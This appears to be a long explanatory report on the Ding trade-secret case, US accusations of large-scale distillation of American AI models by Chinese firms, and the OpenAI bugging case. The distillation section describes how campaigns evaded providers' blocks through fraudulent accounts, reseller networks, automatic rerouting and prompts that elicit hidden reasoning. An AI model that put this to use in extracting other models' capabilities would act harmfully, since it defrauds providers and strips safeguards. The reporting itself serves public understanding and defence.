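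After three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts. The Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, described a theft for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Many later accounts repeat this description, although the judge has since overturned that part of the verdict.

Ding asked for a new trial, partly because he believed prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected this claim in June 2026 and, on 29 June, upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported that Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan, which Ding was then forming with a business partner in China. Chhabria postponed a decision on the espionage counts.

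### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. To overturn a jury's conviction, a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution and still conclude that no rational jury could have found the charge proved beyond a reasonable doubt. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quoted Chhabria's description of "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction "despite lacking sufficient evidence to prove an element".

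The element was Ding's intention or knowledge that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had set out their evidence for it in the indictment:

| Evidence | Date | Connection to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| Slides for Zhisuan's staff and potential investors | 17 November 2023 | Cited national policies that encourage high-performance computing and home-grown AI |
| Application to a talent programme in Shanghai | December 2023 | Promised to help China reach the international level in computing power |
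| Internal Zhisuan memo | 14 December 2023 | Planned to sell services to government agencies and universities under state control |

Chinese talent programmes offer salaries, funds or laboratory space to people who do research abroad in exchange for bringing their knowledge to China. Prosecutors also relied on a document that Ding sent to a Zhisuan chat group on 29 November 2023. It mentioned the group's experience with Google's computing platform, said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", and then proposed a version suited to China's national conditions.

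The dates were a problem for the prosecution. Every count in the indictment covers a period that ended on 17 April 2023, and the earliest item in the table comes exactly seven months later. Someone who takes a document for one purpose and later thinks of another did not have the second purpose at the time of the theft. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

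The prosecutor Casey Boome replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, because he later carried out such a plan. This is possible, but it assumes the point in dispute. Ding could just as well have decided to start a company first and looked for customers later. The evidence of his commercial motive was much stronger, because he was discussing a job with Rongshu and forming Zhisuan during the same months he was uploading the files.

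In December 2023, while applying to the talent programme, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. The prosecutor Molly Priedeman also argued that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime". If the download was part of the theft, Ding's intentions at the time of the download would count.

Chhabria answered that the theft was complete in April, and that the government had never told the jury Ding committed theft in December. Fondo said the prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences". His criticism was fair, since they had chosen the dates in the indictment. They would have avoided the timing problem if they had built the case around the download from the start.

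It might have failed anyway, because Chhabria also found the later evidence weak. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quoted his finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government", or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who was. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023.

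This distinction is easier to challenge than the argument about dates. The law covers a defendant who merely knows that a government will benefit, and a state university benefits from buying a better computing system, whatever the seller's motive. But on that broader reading, almost any company that hopes for public contracts would be acting for the state's benefit. Chhabria's reading limits the more serious offence to people who aim to help a government, or at least know that the theft itself will help one.

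The slides and application are also weak evidence of loyalty because Ding wrote them to get money. Founders in many countries quote their government's priorities when they want funding. The Wire China reported that at the Beijing conference, Ding showed a slide naming him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a large computing platform. That was an exaggerated sales pitch, and his promises to China may have been exaggerated too.

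Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of a foreign purpose. An inept thief can still intend to help a government, but prosecutors needed the jury to infer that Ding was following a plan from May 2022, and ineptitude makes that harder to believe.

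### How courts decided earlier cases

Prosecutors have won economic espionage cases when they could show a connection with a state body before or during the theft. Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer in California, kept documents about the space shuttle and other projects at home. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Chung* (2011) and discussed a letter he sent to a professor in Harbin in 1979. He wrote that he wished to contribute "to China's Four Modernizations", the country's programme of economic and technical development. More correspondence followed in 1985.

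Those letters were better evidence of purpose than the slides in Ding's case, even though they were much older, because they came before the conduct that prosecutors charged. A person may hold a purpose for years after expressing it, but a purpose first expressed in November is much weaker evidence of what that person intended the previous April.

In other cases there was a buyer. Walter Liew sold DuPont's methods for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned firms. His was the first economic espionage conviction by a federal jury, and he had to give up $28 million in illegal profits, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors also accused the state-owned Pangang Group of seeking the technology, but they permanently dropped that case in July 2026 after fifteen years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old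 Economic Espionage Case*.

Like Ding, Hao Zhang wanted to build a business, but his had a Chinese state university as a partner. Zhang worked for Skyworks, an American maker of wireless components, and a former classmate worked for its competitor Avago. Prosecutors said the two took designs for filters that keep a phone's radio signals apart and used them in a venture with Tianjin University. Judge Edward Davila heard the case without a jury and convicted Zhang of economic espionage and trade secret theft in June 2020. He found that Zhang had intended to benefit China and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

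The case of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, is closer to Ding's and more helpful to the prosecution. Zheng had his own companies in China and sought funding and partnerships from government bodies and universities there. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage but not of several other charges, and he was sentenced to 24 months in prison. Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* reports that the appeals court upheld the conviction and rejected the argument that the offence requires a foreign government to have coordinated the theft. Seeking state money can therefore be evidence of the necessary intent. However, Zheng's conspiracy charge concerned a continuing agreement, while the evidence about the state in Ding's case dates from after the theft had ended.

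American prosecutors had nearly the reverse problem with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker whose connection to the state was plain but whose part in a theft they couldn't prove. In 2018 they accused it of conspiring to steal designs from Micron, an American competitor, through its Taiwanese partner UMC. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua denied wrongdoing and went to trial without a jury. Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's secrets.

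### The sentence and Ding's appeal

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution for Google's losses. Reports of his fine conflict. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gave it as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave it as $25,000.

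Ding's sentence is light, but other trade secret thieves in California have received similar ones. Peter Kim, who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them at his next job with a Chinese start-up, got eight months. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber, got 18 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Levandowski received a longer sentence than Ding even though his case involved no foreign state and he pleaded guilty, which usually shortens a prison term.

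Chenguang Gong also pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and received 46 months in prison. The Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes the technology he took as designed to detect nuclear missile launches and help fighter planes evade missiles. A link to China clearly does not determine the length of a sentence, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

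AI companies also accuse people of theft when no foreign state is involved. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before he moved to OpenAI, an American competitor. OpenAI has said that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. The same allegation would probably have drawn talk of espionage if the engineer had taken a job in Beijing.

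Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, since an appeals court can restore the verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* called the standard for such an appeal demanding. But the appeals judges would review the evidence afresh and, like the trial judge, would have to read it in the prosecution's favour. The harder task for prosecutors would be connecting the uploads to the evidence about the Chinese state.

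### The October sanctions

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft: Ding's company Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. Ding had joined MiraclePlus's start-up programme, and in November 2023 he had agreed to give an affiliate of the firm 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for investment. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that, according to the State Department, MiraclePlus had provided Zhisuan's early funding and Ding had promoted his ability to reproduce Google's technology in China.

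The sanctions on one of the MiraclePlus funds freeze any property under American control and ban all transactions except imports of goods, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). They also restrict loans from American banks. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Chinese government strongly opposed the sanctions.

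The sanctions came two months after Chhabria's ruling and are consistent with it. The law behind them, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, covers foreign people and companies that engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explained. It does not require a benefit to the Chinese government, which prosecutors had failed to prove. The State Department could rely on the theft, for which Ding's convictions still stand.

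Sanctions also require a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction. A jury must hear both sides and be sure of the defendant's guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while government officials can decide that a company meets the test in the sanctions law without first convincing a court. The company can challenge the decision afterwards, but judges usually give the government considerable freedom in such cases.

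This difference matters most for MiraclePlus, because no jury has considered its conduct. Prosecutors described its investment in Zhisuan in the indictment but did not accuse it of a crime. MiraclePlus signed the investment agreement six months after Ding's main uploads ended, and an investor can fund a start-up without knowing what files its founder has.

The government first imposed sanctions under the law in February 2026, against brokers who bought and resold stolen technology and an affiliate of theirs in the United Arab Emirates. Lawyers at King & Spalding concluded in *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* that the law may apply to businesses that benefit from a theft or make it easier, even if they took no direct part in it.

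Fujian Jinhua's experience suggests that such measures can outlast a criminal case. The Commerce Department restricted the company's access to American technology in 2018, days before prosecutors announced their charges, and its acquittal in 2024 did not automatically lift the restrictions. A successful appeal by Ding would likewise not automatically end the sanctions on Zhisuan or its investors, though it would overturn the verdict the State Department relied on.

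## The dispute over training on American models' outputs

American companies and officials accuse several Chinese AI developers of putting millions of questions to American models, often through accounts opened under false pretences, and training their own models on the answers. Ding, by contrast, took files that Google kept confidential. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and AI developers everywhere use it. The Chinese government says the accusations are baseless.

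### How one model learns from another

The developer first decides what its own model, the student, should do better, such as fixing faulty code. It prepares thousands of prompts that call for that skill and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, usually through an interface that lets software submit them automatically. It discards the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, then trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that each word of the teacher's answer becomes more probable, given the words before it. After enough examples, the student gives answers similar to the teacher's when asked new questions of the same kind.

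Training on an American model's outputs doesn't always take many examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train an Alibaba model. The project is one of many in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of this approach was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

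The teacher can also score the student's repeated attempts at a task against a list of criteria. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A student trained this way isn't limited to imitating the teacher's wording.

Training on a model's answers doesn't require a break-in, because the company sells those answers. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 and that Google still uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Academics also distil commercial models, and the companies mostly accept this. They object when someone uses the answers to build a competing product, which their terms of use restrict.

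Because the student learns only from the answers it sees, it mostly doesn't acquire skills that the prompts didn't call for, or the teacher's weights and training methods. The distiller also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. Toner told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't be used to steal a whole model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilled copies of its model, Claude, are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because distillers have little reason to collect refusals, though they could add their own safeguards.

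### From DeepSeek to Alibaba

The dispute began with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data included web pages containing text generated by OpenAI's models, as does the training data of most recent language models.

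OpenAI told a House committee in a memo on 12 February 2026 that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, The News reported. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to passages that Just Security quoted.

Eleven days later Anthropic published the first detailed figures. It accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest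 distillation campaign yet against Claude* described the skills the campaign targeted.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scoring of answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, image recognition |
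| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and multi-step tasks |

DeepSeek, the company that made distillation a political issue, accounts for less than 1 percent of the February total. Its 150,000 exchanges are still thirty times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers started with. The larger totals are harder to interpret because a model may need dozens of exchanges to complete one programming task.

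If spread evenly, the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign come to about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic says the developers bought access from resellers who run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with other customers' requests. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two when it counted the exchanges.

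Anthropic's best evidence concerns MiniMax. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still going on, and the timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. But it did not publish the logs, so outsiders can't check any of this, and it competes with the companies it accused.

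In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3. AI researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

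Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, joked in reply that since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia seems to have counted from Fable's return. Anthropic had first released it on 9 June, then disabled it worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. A few extra days would still not be enough to build a model, but they could be enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, where distillation is often most useful. Xia's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot copied K3 from Fable, but not to the claim that Fable's answers improved K3.

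### The advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, then made a broader accusation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of words, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

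The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that let Chinese customers get around the American companies' regional bans. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions to save money. When a company blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. Some distillers checked the quality of the answers in case the American company had started deliberately making them worse.

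The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used but doesn't present the evidence for the lists. It says DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But the dozen include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, in which case the agencies gave the wrong period. Neither model can have contributed to the version of R1 released in January 2025.

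The agencies also conclude from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development rather than a supplement, but scale alone can't show that. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of American models' answers would be less than a thousandth of that. A small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training, so the agencies may be right, but they would need evidence of how the data affected the models.

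The agencies have a stronger case when they criticise the $5.6 million often quoted as the cost of DeepSeek's breakthrough. They say the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said the sum covered only V3's final training run and not the research before it.

The agencies are cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. None of the six companies responded to its requests for comment.

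### China's replies

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears, Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

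Chinese officials conceded slightly more in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that collecting answers from leading models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where theft had occurred, an American official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

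China's commerce ministry also accuses Washington of a double standard. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, though it names none. Prominent American developers have built products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But those models are open-weight, meaning that their developers let anyone download them. Using them is therefore different from using a model whose owner has refused permission.

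The American government has been moving towards a similar distinction. Axios reported in July that the administration was treating small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, while condemning industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts. This answers part of the Chinese complaint, since the administration accepts the technique and objects to the deception. It is less clear how the administration would treat a company that breaches the terms by distilling on a large scale through its own honestly registered account.

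### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in the answer it gave.

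The documents that Reuters collected show that distillation has spread from universities into Chinese industry. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers said they had used OpenAI's models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined the material and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, so that a smaller model could learn to coordinate the agents.

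These projects added particular skills to smaller models. They are good evidence that the practice is common, but weak evidence that China's best models depend on it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind. She had read the American companies' reports and accepted that the campaigns took place, but she questioned how much effect they had, which public information doesn't settle. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results, which only the developers can do.

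If Chinese companies are catching up through their own ideas, American export controls on chips look less effective. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that the companies' progress depends in significant part on distillation, and that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips. But a developer that can buy good training data for the price of a subscription needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, so distillation could also weaken the controls.

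### Whether it is espionage

American trade secret law covers people who obtain a secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception", as well as people who steal one. Opening an account in a false name might count as deception. It would be harder to show that the information is secret, because a company that sells answers to the public and lets customers publish them can't easily claim that each answer is confidential.

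The reasoning behind an answer is a better candidate for trade secret protection, because several companies hide the full text of that reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. That produces useful training material, but the model writes a new account, which may differ from its original reasoning. Toner raised the possibility that a court might treat distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

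Otherwise, the clearest violation is breach of contract. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said that the distillers had broken their terms of service. A company can close a customer's account or sue over such a breach, but the breach isn't a crime by itself. American export controls also didn't cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

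A charge of economic espionage would also require the element that failed in Ding's case, an intended or known benefit to the Chinese state. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. The state connection is clearer in the military, where researchers have trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review, published by MyJoyOnline, of more than 80 papers and patents. The researchers described this openly, which would be unusual for espionage.

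"Espionage" is therefore a poor description of most of what the companies report. The distillers used false identities and hidden routes, as a spy might, to buy a service that the seller had refused them, whereas Ding took documents that Google had never offered to anyone. The distillers' methods are still good evidence that they knew they were breaking the rules.

### What changed for users

Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The ban most affects people who obey it, because developers willing to pay a reseller can often get around it.

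After the February discoveries, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and independent researchers also use these routes to get cheap or special access. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through its programming interface.

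Since introducing o1 in September 2024, OpenAI has also hidden its models' full reasoning text and shown users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Hiding the text prevents rivals from training on it, but also makes it harder for customers to find where an answer went wrong and for outside researchers to study how the models reason.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also started to share some information about distillation attempts, though Toner had heard that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of breaking competition law. A White House memo of April 2026 promised to help the companies coordinate, but Lawfare found its specific commitments underwhelming.

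The most contentious measure is the three agencies' September advice that companies "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies suggested telling legitimate researchers, but a company would first have to recognise them. A researcher testing a model's reliability may send it thousands of nearly identical questions, much as a distiller does, and if the company mistook the researcher for a distiller, the altered answers would end up in the published results.

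## The recording device found at OpenAI

In late September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at the company, of putting it there. The recorder could have picked up conversations that OpenAI kept from most of its own staff, whereas distillers pay for answers that an AI company sells to the public.

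Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting private conversations. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, his home country, but officials presented the arrest as a national security matter from the first day.

### What the complaint alleges

Alfozan, 35, has been a legal resident of the United States since September 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) summarises the FBI agent's affidavit, the sworn statement that supports the complaint. The affidavit's account starts around mid-August 2026. The agent says Alfozan asked an AI assistant for OpenAI employees which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. Any fairly new employee might ask these questions, so they mean little without what followed.

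Between 24 and 30 September, someone used the account of one of Alfozan's family members to ask a chatbot for help building a recorder. The complaint does not charge the family member. The FBI attributes the questions to Alfozan because the account referred to his own chatbot account and shared technical identifiers with it. Such identifiers usually point to a device or an internet connection rather than a person, so this link is weaker than the physical evidence.

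OpenAI believes someone put the recorder in the room on about 28 September. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it that day from 2.18 p.m. to 6.30 p.m. They had recorded him near the room on ten days that month. On about 30 September staff found the device plugged into the back of the television and wrapped in toilet paper, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

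By 5 October OpenAI was working with the FBI, and the room had a camera. At about 1.20 p.m. that day, the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Some later reports claim the footage shows him planting the recorder, which can't be right, because staff had found it five days earlier.

Alfozan left a bag in a printer room the same day. OpenAI's security staff searched it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board from the same manufacturer. They removed the board. Alfozan reported the bag lost to the company and collected it around noon the next day. He then wrote that several things had been stolen from it, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and some headphones, but he did not list the board.

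The bag may be the most damaging evidence in the complaint, because it held both a recorder and Alfozan's wallet. But an engineer can have a harmless reason to own such a board, and might leave a small part off a list of stolen valuables. If the security staff searched the bag at the FBI's request, his lawyers could also argue that the agents needed a warrant.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia. A court unsealed the complaint on 13 October.

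### A single count of interception

The complaint accuses Alfozan of one offence under the Wiretap Act, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. In October, the FBI could not show that the recorder had captured any conversation. OpenAI copied its memory card, but nobody could recover or decrypt any files. Gioino noted that the company and the Department of Justice described the contents as encrypted, while the FBI agent wrote only that they "may have been". Because the charge covers attempts, prosecutors can still win if they prove that Alfozan hid the device to capture private conversations he was not part of.

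Prosecutors don't have to prove who would have listened to the recordings, and they left that open in a filing on 18 October. They wrote that Alfozan might have wanted "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects", to help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They called his conduct criminal whatever his motive and warned that the investigation could lead to "additional serious charges".

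### What officials said on the first day

Senior officials had sounded more certain five days earlier, when the Department of Justice announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to "the global super intelligence race" and to protecting intellectual property "from foreign threats". Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called protecting such technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, said the arrest showed his office's efforts to prosecute "those who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint".

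Patel stayed closest to the evidence. He said Alfozan had "allegedly" hidden the recorder to capture sensitive communications about the company's technology, and the complaint lists technical progress among the subjects discussed in the room. Missakian went furthest beyond the evidence, because the complaint charges no theft. Clayton named no foreign government, but his words appeared under a headline that began "Saudi National Arrested". Al-Monitor pointed out that the complaint does not allege spying.

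Alfozan's arrest was followed by an argument about foreign staff at AI companies, but his nationality does not prove anything about what he did. A headline calling him an OpenAI engineer would have been just as accurate.

The officials may have known more than the complaint contained. Prosecutors often begin with the charge they can prove soonest, especially when a suspect is about to leave the country. If they had more serious evidence, they had good reason to present it when arguing over bail.

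### Why the judge first refused bail

That argument began on 19 October before Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who handles the early stages of federal cases. Under the Bail Reform Act, a judge can jail a defendant before trial as a flight risk only if no conditions would reasonably ensure that the defendant returns to court. Alfozan's Saudi contacts therefore mattered at the hearing, even though they are not part of the charge.

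Prosecutors said Alfozan had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. They alleged that the royal was recruiting him for a planned Saudi AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

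The messages are good evidence that he had somewhere to go but much weaker evidence of spying, since a foreign job offer is legal and the exchange prosecutors quoted was about where he should work.

Prosecutors also pointed to the one-way tickets to Riyadh he held for himself, his wife and their baby son for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he often booked one-way flights to fit his travel around work. They counted 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021, of which 96, or 70 percent, were one-way (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case comes to court*). They said he had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia with his family and then come back to his home and career in the Bay Area. The count makes the tickets less suspicious, but it would help him more if it included earlier trips to Saudi Arabia from which he returned.

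Alfozan's lawyer William Pernik also told the judge that his client had a green card, wanted to stay in the United States, and was only weeks away from citizenship, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal's coverage.

A letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover all of Alfozan's bail troubled Tse most. He asked whether the consulate would pay even if he set the amount at $10 million, and said the offer looked like a "blank check". A bond keeps defendants in the country because they, or people close to them, lose money if they flee, so it doesn't work if a wealthy government has promised to pay.

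Prosecutors also alleged that the Saudi government had bought plane tickets for the defendant's wife and son a few days after the arrest, although lawyers on both sides said she had left sooner on another flight. Governments often help citizens arrested abroad, and such help is weak evidence that the government directed anything before the arrest. But an offer to pay any sum is unusual and bears directly on whether a defendant will stay in the country.

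Tse kept Alfozan in jail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back," Tse said. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and two men charged in the Twitter case, who prosecutors believed were there, have never stood trial.

### Release on a $1 million bond

Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, and the court set his trial for January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). His lawyer, David Rizk, then asked Tse to reconsider, writing that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, or for the "speculation" that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quoted the motion and the response, in which prosecutors said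 that Alfozan still had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" and that his motion presumed "without support" that their investigation was over. This was a fair point about an unfinished investigation, but it did not provide evidence for either theory.

On 24 November Tse granted the release. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn't have that." He was describing the evidence before him that day and did not rule out that Alfozan had spied.

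Without a link to espionage, Alfozan is also less likely to flee. A defendant who faces at most five years in prison has less reason to run than one who expects a charge of economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen. Saudi Arabia would have less reason to get him out of the country if he had never worked for it.

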